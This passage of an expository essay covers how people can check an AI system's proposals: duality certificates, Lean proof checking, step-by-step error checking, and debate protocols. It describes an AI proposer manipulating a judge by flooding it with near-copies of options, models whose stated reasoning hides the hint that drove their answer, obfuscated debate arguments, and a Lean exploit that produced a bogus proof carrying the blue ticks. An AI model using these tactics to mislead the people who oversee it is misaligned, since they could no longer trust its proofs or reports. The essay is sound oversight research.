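Random order stops the proposer from deciding which option comes last, but it doesn't remove the cycle. If the planner takes A, B and C in random order, each wins a third of the time, so the result is fair but arbitrary. The proposer can still change these odds through what it submits. To favor A, it can submit ten near-copies of B instead of one. C, the only option that beats A, is then more likely to lose to a copy of B before it meets A, and A's chance of winning rises from 33% to 49%. To prevent this, the judge would have to limit how many options each source can submit or group the near-copies together.

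## When checking the stated premises is enough

So far, every remedy has had the judge evaluate more options or evaluate the same option again. The judge could instead ask the proposer to argue for its option, and then check the argument. For example, an AI system might tell the parcel company's planner that network B is the cheapest possible and give its reasons. The planner can accept this after checking only those reasons if five conditions hold:

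1. The argument states every premise it relies on.
2. The planner can check each premise separately.
3. The conclusion follows from the premises by rules that the planner trusts.
4. No omitted fact would overturn the conclusion.
5. The conclusion is the one the planner wanted.

Checking the stated premises is often not enough for everyday arguments. Suppose the system writes, "The port site costs €90,000 a year and the motorway site costs €110,000, so rent the port site." The planner can confirm both rents with two phone calls and still make the wrong choice, because the argument also relies on the unstated premise that the sites are otherwise equal. The system might also state a premise that nobody can confirm today, such as that demand near the port will grow by 4% a year for a decade.

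True premises can also lead to a false conclusion if the reasoning is bad. If an empty warehouse has room for 100 pallets of tyres and has room for 100 pallets of paint, it doesn't follow that it has room for both. And if the planner wanted to know which site makes the whole network cheapest, even a perfect argument about rent doesn't establish that.

Omitted facts matter only when the argument doesn't prove its conclusion. If network B costs €3.8 million and the budget is €4 million, then B is within budget, and no other fact can change that as long as both figures are correct. But lower rent at the port site is only a reason to prefer it, and the planner might reject the site after learning that it floods every winter.

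Long arguments are risky even when the planner can check every premise. If each check is right 99% of the time and the mistakes are independent, a planner who makes 50 checks gets them all right only about 61% of the time.

### A short proof that no option is better

Some claims of optimality meet all five conditions. Suppose a depot handles two kinds of pallet:

| | Earnings | Staff time | Loading bay time |
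|---|---|---|---|
| Express pallet | €500 | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| Standard pallet | €400 | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Available each day | | 24 hours | 6 hours |

Let $x$ and $y$ be the average numbers of express and standard pallets per day, so fractions are allowed. In hundreds of euros, the depot wants to maximise $5x + 4y$ subject to

$$6x + 4y \le 24, \qquad x + 2y \le 6, \qquad x, y \ge 0.$$

An AI system proposes $x = 3$ and $y = 1.5$, which uses all the staff time and all the bay time and earns 21, or €2,100. There are infinitely many other plans, so the planner can't try them all. But the system also supplies two numbers, ¾ and ½. The planner multiplies the staff limit by ¾ and the bay limit by ½, then adds them:

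$$\tfrac{3}{4}(6x + 4y) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x + 2y) = 5x + 4y \le 18 + 3 = 21.$$

So no plan within both limits earns more than €2,100, and the proposed plan is optimal. The premises are the two limits, which the planner can confirm from the staff rota and the bay timetable. The only rule is that one may multiply inequalities by positive numbers and add them.

The planner doesn't need to know whether the system is honest or how it found the two numbers, because bad numbers can't prove a false claim. With 1 and 0 instead, the planner would get $5x + 4y \le 6x + 4y \le 24$, which is true but too weak to prove that 21 is the best. With ½ and ½, the sum is $3.5x + 3y$, which is less than the earnings, so the planner would reject the argument.

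The same method works for every *linear program*, a problem in which the objective and all the limits are sums of variables times fixed numbers. Write the problem as maximising $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax \le b$ and $x \ge 0$, where $x$ now stands for the whole list of variables. If $u$ is a list of non-negative multipliers with $u^\top A \ge c^\top$, then every permitted $x$ satisfies

$$c^\top x \le u^\top A x \le u^\top b.$$

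This is *weak duality*. Finding the multipliers that give the lowest bound is itself a linear program, called the *dual* of the original. *Strong duality* is the theorem that if both programs have permitted solutions, the lowest bound equals the best achievable value. A proposer with an optimal plan can therefore always find multipliers that prove it optimal. Strong duality is harder to prove, but McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) point out in *Certifying Algorithms* that the user doesn't need it to be convinced. A planner who already has the multipliers needs only the line above.

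The proof covers only the problem as written. If the depot could also earn money by storing furniture, the best mix of express and standard pallets might not be the best use of the building.

### Certifying algorithms

McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm *certifying* if it produces a certificate with every answer, so that the user can check the answer without trusting the program. They know of more than a hundred such algorithms. Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted the approach for their software library after they found a bug in its program for testing whether a network can be drawn without any lines crossing.

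Suppose some pairs of drivers refuse to work together, and the company wants to split all the drivers into two shifts so that no such pair shares a shift. The certificate is the rota if the split is possible, and otherwise a ring with an odd number of drivers, each of whom refuses to work with the next. Drivers around the ring would have to alternate between shifts, but because their number is odd, the last would be on the same shift as the first, whom they also refuse to work with. The manager can follow this argument without knowing why such a ring exists whenever the split is impossible.

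Checking can also correct for rounding errors. Most software for linear programs rounds its numbers, so its solution and multipliers may not match exactly. McConnell and colleagues describe a method that uses fast, rounded arithmetic to find which limits and variables matter, then recomputes the answer from those in exact fractions, so only the exact part has to be right.

Duality no longer gives a complete proof when options have to be whole numbers. Suppose the depot must handle a whole number of each kind of pallet every day. The best plan is then four express pallets, which earn €2,000, but multipliers can't prove it. Any valid multipliers also apply to the plan with one and a half standard pallets, which earns €2,100, so they never give a bound below that. The planner can finish the proof by checking the whole-number plans that earn more than €2,000. Whole pallets always earn a multiple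 of €100, so a better plan within the €2,100 bound would have to earn exactly €2,100. The only such plan is one express pallet and four standard ones, which needs nine hours at the loading bay, more than the depot has.

Here the extra step rules out one case, but other problems may require ruling out an enormous number. McConnell and colleagues give a small travelling salesman problem in which the shortest tour has length 10, while a standard linear program proves only that every tour has length at least 9. From this proof alone, a judge would know that a tour of length 10 is at most one unit too long, but not that it is the shortest. If NP differs from coNP, some optimal options have no short proof that they are optimal.

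McConnell and colleagues also prove that if programmers have a formal proof that a deterministic program is correct, they can make it certifying, in a weak sense, while slowing it down by at most a constant factor. But this doesn't guarantee that checking an answer will be faster than running the program again.

### A valid certificate for the wrong claim

*Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) shows that a judge can easily get a sound proof of something less useful than it seems. The paper considers a team that can release either an AI analyst's original answers or those of an AI reviewer who has read them. The team wants to know which procedure gets more answers right, but has to pay for each verified answer.

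In one test, the two procedures disagreed on five of 48 reports on forecasts of electricity demand in Singapore. Verifying those five proved that the procedures were tied on all 48, because they were either both right or both wrong on each of the other 43. The team could therefore pick either one without losing any correct answers. But when Bui and Mai verified all 48 reports, each procedure was correct on only eight. The proof only compared the procedures with each other, so the team would have needed a threshold check to find out that both were bad.

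Such a proof holds whatever the unverified answers turn out to be, so it is safe even if an interested party chose which five reports to verify. A knowledgeable party can also save a lot of work. Bui and Mai construct cases with $n$ unresolved items in which one well-chosen piece of evidence settles the matter, but any valid search without inside knowledge needs at least $(n+1)/2$ pieces on average in some of these cases. With 99 items, that means at least 50 pieces on average instead of one.

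### What a reader of a Lean proof checks

Computer-checked proofs let people accept arguments far too long to read. A mathematician or AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The reader still has to check the theorem statement and the definitions it uses, find out what the proof assumes, and trust the kernel.

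This can save a lot of reading. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The theorem's statement, that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2, takes one line.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. It recommends stricter checks for proofs that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. For everyday work among honest colleagues, a blue double tick in the editor is enough. A more suspicious reader can have Lean list every axiom a theorem depends on. Three standard axioms are harmless, but the list also shows whether the proof is unfinished or uses axioms that its author added.

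Trail of Bits, a security company, showed why the axiom list matters with a short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had the blue ticks. The proof used a mismatch in how Lean extracts part of a text. If the starting position is extremely far beyond the end of the text, Lean's logical definition gives an empty result, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Combining the two proves that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from that contradiction. The axiom list for this "proof" had a fourth entry, which showed that it relied on the compiled program being correct. Readers could see this false premise only if they asked for the list. The Lean team has since fixed the mismatch.

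The rules themselves can also be faulty. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a kernel bug that let a malicious program obtain a proof of any statement, true or false. A separately written checker called nanoda didn't have this bug, but a proof that also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda could have passed both checkers. Another release note in the same reference describes a kernel bug whose bogus proof nanoda also accepted. As with panels of judges, independent checkers help only if they don't share mistakes.

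The reader can check that a proof proves the intended theorem by writing the theorem statement in a separate file and running a tool called comparator. According to Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, the tool guarantees that the proof establishes the same statement as the reader's file, uses only the axioms that the reader allows, and passes the kernel's check, provided the tool's own assumptions hold. Reservoir also describes a proof about Erdős's unit-distance problem that someone checked this way against a short statement file, without trusting any of the code in the proof.

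An assumption can also be written into the statement of the theorem. In May 2026 the company Logical Intelligence produced a Lean version of a ChatGPT-written counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős. It had proved that the counterexample follows if a certain deep theorem of number theory holds. That is a good result, since mathematicians had already proved that theorem. But such a condition doesn't appear in the list of axioms, so a reader has to look for it in the statement.

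### The proofs of October and November 2026

The formal statement of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis took more reading than that of Fermat's Last Theorem, because it has to describe logical formulas, a computer, and how to count the computer's steps. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's Lean theorem is about an algorithm for counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. The reader has to add that counting a formula's solutions also shows whether it has any.

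The Lean theorem also differs from the one in OpenAI's manuscript. The manuscript gives the running time on the left, while Lean checked the slightly longer one on the right:

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^{O\left(n (\log\log n)^2/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The $O$ allows for a constant factor. Both bounds have the form $2^{o(n)}$, so either one refutes the hypothesis. A reader who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is false can therefore rely on the Lean theorem, but one who wants to use the faster running time has to rely on the manuscript.

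Anthropic kept the file with its formal statement short so people could compare it with the paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company's notes: "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says." AI models made that comparison before publication. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both companies' formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers.

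Another volunteer, Carlos Toledo, noticed that both Lean theorems count steps on a theoretical machine, whereas the papers describe a model of an ordinary computer. In November Toledo reported checks that connect the two. The gap mattered for the exact running times, but it could hardly have changed whether the hypothesis is false, since the standard machine models can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown. Novaknown also quotes Toledo as saying that whether Lean's definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem". No further computer check could replace that reading, because the textbook definition is in English.

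The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI released on 23 November with Lean versions, require a similar reading. The theorem is about the *permanent*, a number computed from a square table. For a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the permanent is $ad + bc$, while the better-known determinant is $ad - bc$. Determinants of large tables are easy to compute, but the theorem is that permanents cannot be computed with polynomially many additions and multiplications. A reader has to confirm that the Lean file defines the permanent correctly and allows both operations, because a version that allowed only additions would be easy to prove and nearly worthless.

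A computer check can give experts confidence in a proof before they understand it. OpenAI's AI answered a question about quantum games that Henry Yuen had left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct because there is a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but he expects to need some time to digest it.

### Statements that don't mean what people intended

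Lean's conventions can change the meaning of a statement that looks right. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, which start at zero, it returns zero if the answer would be negative, so 4 minus 41 is 0. Suppose an AI system proves that "the budget minus the cost is at least zero" for a delivery network, with both amounts written as natural numbers. The statement is true of every network, however expensive.

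A theorem can also be true because nothing meets its conditions. No network has both at most seven depots and at least eight, so any claim about the cost of all such networks is true.

Widely used problem collections have contained mistakes like these. In 2025 Azim Ospanov and colleagues compared the formal and ordinary-language versions of the competition problems in miniF2F, a standard test for AI provers. They found discrepancies in more than half, including simplifications that made the formal problem easier.

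A well-known case is Erdős problem 124, which is about when all sufficiently large whole numbers are sums of distinct powers of certain given numbers. In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof, which turned out to settle an easier version that allows the zeroth power, 1, in the sums. Erdős and his co-authors had also asked about a version that excludes it. Lean correctly checked the theorem, but only people who knew the problem's history could tell which version it answered.

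The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* describes an even simpler mistake, in which users define a statement, give it a name, and think they have proved it. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) reports a proposal to put each open problem in its own file. Anyone could then paste in a claimed solution and see at once whether it had changed the problem or added axioms.

### Checking informal reasoning step by step

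AI systems do most of their reasoning in ordinary language, which no kernel can check. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models find more mistakes if they check each step against only the earlier steps it depends on. The paper defines a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify the step, but would not be enough if any were removed.

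For example, suppose a model reasons as follows:

1. The van carries 12 crates of 8 parcels, which makes 86 parcels.
2. It drops 2 parcels at each of 20 stops, which makes 40.
3. It therefore has 86 − 40 = 46 parcels left.

The multiplication in step 1 is wrong, since 12 × 8 is 96. The subtraction in step 3 is right, but its result is wrong because step 1 is one of its premises. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an *accumulation error*. Their method has one model list the premises of every step, then check each step's arithmetic on its own and its logic against those premises. A simple program then traces the premises and marks every correct step that depends on a faulty one.

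The researchers collected solutions to school and competition mathematics problems and used OpenAI's o1-preview to label each step. They checked 71 of its labels by hand and disagreed with five of the error labels. The table shows how often two models correctly classified steps in school-problem solutions that reached a wrong answer.

| Model and what it saw | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Accumulation errors |
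|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

When the models could see all the earlier steps, they tended to approve whatever came next. The largest improvement was on accumulation errors, which a program detects by following the links. Both models still missed many of the original mistakes, which are the ones the judge most needs to find.

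The method also raises more false alarms. On fully correct solutions, the share of steps Llama judged correctly fell from 98.6% to 94.7%. If its mistakes are independent, it would wrongly object to at least one step in a correct ten-step solution about 42% of the time, up from 13%. The smallest Llama model's overall accuracy on competition problems fell.

Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better. GPT-4o classified about 87% of steps correctly when the researchers had planted the mistake, but only 65% when a model had made it naturally. Tests with planted errors can therefore make a checker look more reliable than it is, and this may also be true for newer models.

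Mathematics problems also include the facts needed to solve them. An AI system's plan for the parcel company would rely on figures for rents, traffic and customer demand, and checking the plan's steps against one another wouldn't show whether those figures are right.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An AI system can give reasons that had little to do with its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model some worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A, then asked a new question. The models became more likely to answer A. Such cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations of biased answers that the researchers reviewed, only one mentioned the cue.

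Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked questions with and without a hint, such as a note that appeared to reveal the answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

None of this matters if the judge has a complete proof and can check all of it. The depot's multipliers prove that €2,100 is the maximum even if the AI system guessed them. If a model picks a wrong answer because of a hint, any argument it gives for that answer must contain a false premise or a bad step. A judge who checks everything can find the fault without knowing about the hint.

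A system's real reasons for a recommendation matter when the judge has to take something on trust. Suppose the system recommends the port site because an advertisement in its instructions praised the landlord, but gives the low rent as its reason. Even if the rent is as stated, the planner would look much harder for drawbacks after learning about the advertisement. The planner would also be wrong to expect the system to choose the site with the lowest rent next time. Stated reasons are therefore weaker evidence about how a system will behave than about whether a conclusion is right.

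### What the proposer leaves out

Economists study omission with *persuasion games*, in which an interested party can withhold facts but can't falsify them. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published an influential analysis in 1986. Suppose a site's flood record gives it a score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. The AI system wants the planner to rent the site and can either show the record or withhold it.

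If the planner treats a missing record as the average score of 3, the system will show every 4 and 5. The planner can then infer that a missing record means 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so the system does better to show every 3 as well. A missing record now means 1 or 2, so the system also shows every 2 and hides only the 1s. A planner who reasons this way assumes the worst about any missing record and learns every score.

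This works only if the planner knows that the system has the record. Suppose instead that half of all sites have no record, as in a model that Ronald Dye published in 1985. The system then hides scores of 1 and 2, and the planner can do no better than value every site without a record at

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times 3 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac15(1 + 2)}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac25} \approx 2.57.$$

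The worst sites are now overrated, and some sites with no record are underrated through nobody's fault. People also don't seem suspicious enough. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published experiments in 2021 in which participants rated undisclosed quality too favourably.

The planner also has to think of floods, because someone who doesn't know to ask for a flood record can't be suspicious when it is missing. Dai raises the same difficulty about illegible problems.

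Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein (2004) considered a judge who knows which facts matter but has time to check only one. Suppose a network is acceptable only if it is both affordable and resilient, and the four combinations are equally likely. The AI system always tries to get the network approved and can claim anything. The planner can check either cost or resilience, but not both.

The check doesn't help here if all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose the planner approves an acceptable network with probability $p$. A network that is only affordable can come with the same claims, and it will pass whenever the planner checks the cost. One that is only resilient will pass whenever the planner checks resilience. The approval probabilities of these two bad networks add up to at least $p$, and the planner rejects the acceptable network with probability $1 - p$. The expected number of mistakes over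 the four cases is therefore at least one, so the planner could do just as well by rejecting everything.

A single check helps more when qualities come in degrees. Suppose cost and resilience each get a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a network is acceptable if the scores add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the planner should let the system choose which score to reveal and approve the network if that score is at least ⅔. The planner then makes a mistake one time in six, compared with one in two when approving everything. But some approved networks are still unacceptable, even though the planner checked the revealed score and found it correct.

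### A proof that a refrigerator is best

In a variant of Wentworth's refrigerator example, an AI system gives the buyer a mathematical proof that one refrigerator is the best. A proof checker could verify the steps, but Wentworth says he doesn't understand his own long-term values well enough to tell whether assumptions about them are right.

Suppose refrigerator A scores 9 for running costs and 5 for space, while B scores 5 and 9. If the buyer gives running costs a weight of $w$ and space a weight of $1 - w$, A is worth $5 + 4w$ and B is worth $9 - 4w$. One valid proof starts from the premise that $w$ is 0.6 and concludes that A is better, while another starts from 0.4 and concludes that B is better. Comparing the steps of the two proofs won't help the buyer choose.

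The proposer can sometimes use a weaker premise. Here A is better whenever $w$ is more than ½, so the buyer only has to decide whether running costs matter more than space. If A were better on both running costs and space, the proof wouldn't depend on the weights.

This makes the buyer's task easier, but Wentworth's objection also applies to the list of features. Both proofs assume that only running costs and space matter. The refrigerator's hum might later keep the buyer awake, and the buyer could not have learned from either proof that noise belonged on the list.

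## Using opposed AI systems to find a better option or a false premise

A buyer who reads one AI system's proof that a refrigerator is the best may never think about how noisy it is. A second system rewarded for overturning the recommendation would have a reason to mention the noise or look for a quieter model. The buyer then only has to recognise the better option or false premise when the second system points it out, rather than search for it.

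### A challenger with a better option

In the simplest arrangement, one AI system proposes option A. A second system sees A and may offer option B, and it earns a reward only if the judge prefers B to A. Papers on debate usually call the proposer Alice and the challenger Bob.

Suppose the judge always compares two options correctly and Bob always finds a better option if there is one. Then A survives the challenge exactly when A is optimal. The judge settles a question that may have no short proof by making at most one comparison, while Bob searches through the alternatives. Alice has a reason to propose the best option straight away, because any other option will lose.

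In the 12 kg crate example, if Alice proposes {6, 5}, Bob answers with {5, 4, 3}, and the judge adds up the two short lists to compare them. If Alice proposes {5, 4, 3}, Bob has nothing better to offer.

No real challenger is perfect, so A's survival is only evidence that A is the best. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 30% chance that Alice's network is the cheapest possible, and Bob finds a cheaper one 80% of the time when one exists. If Bob comes back with nothing, the chance that Alice's network is the cheapest rises to

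$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 68\%.$$

With a challenger that succeeds 99% of the time, the figure would rise to about 98%. The planner therefore needs to know how good Bob is at this kind of search, which is hard to measure on problems where nobody knows the best answer.

A strong challenger can make the result worse if the judge makes mistakes, because Bob searches through every option, including the ones the judge overrates. If one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that guarantees the top score, a perfect challenger will find it and beat the best honest answer. If the judge's preferences run in a cycle, as they do when the planner counts criteria, Bob may be able to beat every option, in which case the planner learns nothing about A from seeing it lose.

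Alice therefore needs a chance to reply. In Irving and colleagues' holiday example, Bob counters Alice's suggestion of Alaska with Bali, and Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side doesn't believe any further reply would change the traveller's mind.

Alice isn't allowed to switch to Hawaii halfway through, because Bob only had to show that Alaska wasn't the best choice. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument, and the traveller hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers only if the decision depends on them.

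### Why more rounds can settle harder questions

Each extra turn lets a debate settle questions with one more "there is" or "for every". As before, $H$ is a polynomial-time algorithm that stands in for the judge, and $q$ is the question.

| Who speaks | The answer is "yes" if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $H(q)$ is true | P |
| Alice | there is an $x$ such that $H(q,x)$ is true | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | there is an $x$ such that for every $y$, $H(q,x,y)$ is true | $\Sigma_2^p$ |
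| Alice and Bob in turn, for polynomially many turns | there is an $x_0$ such that for every $x_1$ there is an $x_2$… | PSPACE |

Irving and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which a debate with optimal play and polynomially many turns gives the right answer. The proof uses the standard fact that every PSPACE question can be written in the form in the last row. Alice chooses the values after "there is", trying to make $H$ true, and Bob chooses the values after "for every", trying to make it false. If the whole statement is true, Alice can always reply to Bob's choices in a way that leads to $H$ being true, and otherwise Bob can always reply to hers in a way that leads to $H$ being false. So when both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the statement is true.

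Counting prime numbers shows how a judge can settle a question without doing most of the work. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

1. The judge asks how the seven divide between 1–8 and 9–16. Alice says four and three. The four is right, so Bob points to 9–16.
2. Alice divides the three into one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob points to 13–16.
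3. Alice divides the two into one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob points to 15–16.
4. Alice says that the prime is 15. The judge notices that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

However Alice divides a false total between the two halves, the count for at least one half must be false. If her total is true, she can give a true count at every step, leaving Bob no false count to challenge. For the numbers up to $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$), the debate takes 50 steps instead of four. The judge checks some additions and whether one number is prime.

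In the theorem, the judge can be a different algorithm for each problem, so it doesn't show that any particular person could judge all these debates. It also assumes that Bob always knows which half is false, which in the example means he has to be able to count primes.

### Cross-examining a long calculation

*Debate is efficient with your time* counts the bits that a judge has to read. It relies on *cross-examination*, in which one side writes out a whole calculation and the other side points to a single mistake in it.

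The calculation is a *circuit*, a network of simple parts called gates. Each gate takes two true-or-false values and returns one, and the last gate's output is the answer. An "and" gate returns true only if both inputs are true, and an "or" gate returns true if at least one is.

Suppose Alice argues that the answer is "no" and Bob argues that it is "yes".

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit.
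2. Bob either accepts this record or points to one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge looks up that gate's value and its two inputs, and checks whether they match.
4. If they don't match, Bob wins. Bob also wins by pointing to the last gate if Alice has recorded a "yes" there. Otherwise Alice wins.

For example, a van may leave if the papers are signed and either the driver or the stand-in is present. The papers are signed and the stand-in is present, but the driver is absent, so the correct answer is "yes". To claim "no", Alice has to record a false value at one of the gates, and Bob then points to that gate. The false value is at the "or" gate if Alice writes that neither person is present, and at the "and" gate if Alice admits that one of them is present but still answers "no".

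The same reasoning applies to any circuit. If every gate's recorded value followed from its inputs, the final answer would be right, so a wrong answer requires at least one gate whose value is wrong given its inputs. When the correct answer is "no", Alice can record every value truthfully and Bob can't find a mistake.

A circuit with $2^{20}$ gates has about a million of them. The judge needs 20 bits to read which gate Bob means, then one bit for the gate's value and two for its inputs, for a total of 23. In general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge has to read at most

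$$\log_2(\text{number of gates}) + 3$$

bits, so doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit. No method can do much better in general. If an answer depends on all $n$ bits of the question, the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits.

The debaters can also use cross-examination to check the judge's own reasoning. After a long debate, Alice can write out the calculation the judge would have done, and Bob can point to a wrong step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that whenever a polynomial-time judge can settle a question by debate, a judge who reads only a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ can settle it too. For the hardest of these questions, the number of bits still grows in proportion to $\log n$ even if the judge can make random choices.

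These counts assume that the judge never misreads anything and that somebody has already expressed the question as a circuit.

### When nobody can find the mistake

Writing out a full justification is often impractical. A system that had written a large change to a program would have to explain in advance how and why every piece works. In *recursive debate*, the two sides instead focus on one disputed point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob claims that one function returns a wrong value. Alice traces through the function to defend it. Bob disputes one step, which calls a standard library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can quickly check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the program.

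This requires Bob to know where the mistake is. Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020, debaters came across an exception called an *obfuscated argument*, which breaks a false claim into so many difficult steps that an equally able opponent knows one step must be wrong but can't find it.

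Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. Bob can run a fast test that proves the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Alice can do this without knowing the factors. Exactly one of the ten claims is false, and nobody knows a practical way to find out which. If Bob picks a range that contains no factor, everything Alice says from then on is true, and Alice wins.

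The judge could run the fast test too, but other questions may have no such test. The judge also can't side with Bob whenever he insists there is a mistake somewhere, because he could say the same about a correct argument. Christiano's claim that flaws are easy to confirm doesn't help here, because Bob can't point to one.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

In *prover-estimator debate*, first published in 2025, Alice still breaks the claim into sub-claims, but Bob now estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks one sub-claim and argues that Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

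In the example with the 600-digit number, Bob can give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor, which is consistent with one of the ten claims being false. To win, Alice would have to show that 90% is wrong for a particular range. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the obscurity now puts Alice at a disadvantage.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't tell apart from the truth, using not much more computing power than she does. But Bob can also defeat some true arguments by slightly doubting many of their steps. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims. For a program, this might mean running many overlapping tests, so that the case for the program survives doubts about any one of them.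 If Alice has no stable argument, the judge may reject a true claim, but a false claim still loses on average.

The original main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected it and became coauthors of the July 2026 revision. The corrected guarantee is limited because it holds only on average over many questions and Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice plays.

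### Rejecting arguments that are too fragile

The same three researchers then designed a simpler method that works for every individual question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the example of a claim that counts as true if most published papers on a subject are correct and support it.

Suppose there are 99 papers, and the claim counts as true if at least 50 of them support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which are wrong, and have at least a 17/66 chance, slightly more than one in four, of finding a paper that doesn't support the claim.

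Now suppose Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim. A single bad paper among them would reverse the conclusion, so Bob might have to check all 50. Under this method, Bob can point out that the argument is this fragile, and Alice loses immediately.

Li and colleagues measure fragility with *fractional block sensitivity*, written $\rho$. Suppose Alice must lie about enough sub-claims to reverse the conclusion, and chooses them at random in a way that minimizes the highest chance that any one sub-claim is a lie. That minimum is $1/\rho$. If 66 papers support the claim, it is 17/66, so $\rho$ is just under 4. If 50 papers support the claim, $\rho$ is 50. If all 99 papers had to support the claim and Alice said that they did, $\rho$ would be 99.

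Bob can calculate $\rho$ by solving a linear program. The solution of its dual gives the probability with which he should pick each sub-claim to guarantee at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a lie. In the example with 66 papers, the probabilities are equal.

The debate then moves to the sub-claim that Bob picked. Alice must break it into further sub-claims, again within the agreed limit on $\rho$, and this repeats for $d$ levels. At the bottom, a person judges one small claim. If Alice's original claim was false, the chance of catching Alice is at least $1/\rho^d$.

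Suppose $\rho$ is 4, each claim splits into $q = 99$ sub-claims, and there are three levels. Then

$$\rho^d = 4^3 = 64, \qquad q^d = 99^3 = 970{,}299.$$

Each debate takes one human judgement and has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim. About 300 debates would expose it with 99% probability, while checking everything at the bottom level would take 970,299 human judgements.

This calculation assumes the person never makes a mistake. If people wrongly reject 1% of true claims, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 300 debates about 95% of the time. The judge would then have to compare how often Alice loses with how often an honest system would lose. If people also wrongly accept 1% of false claims, an honest Alice loses 1% of debates and a dishonest one at least 2.5%. Telling these rates apart fairly reliably would take around 1,000 debates, and people's mistakes would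 have to be independent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explicitly accounts for such mistakes in a setting with one AI system and one person. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better under the same assumptions. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, the claims at the bottom are all different, and the judge should be right with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, then any method needs at least

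$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

human judgements. With $\rho = 4$, three levels and a 10% chance of error, that is at least 52. The limit holds even if Bob is honest and the judge can see the whole structure of the argument.

The proof treats human judgement as a black box, so the only way to learn what a person would say about a claim is to ask them. Complexity theorists have much more powerful methods for when the checker's rules are available as a formula. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt those methods to people, since this would require something like reading the code of human judgement. They leave open whether a smaller relaxation of the black-box assumption would help.

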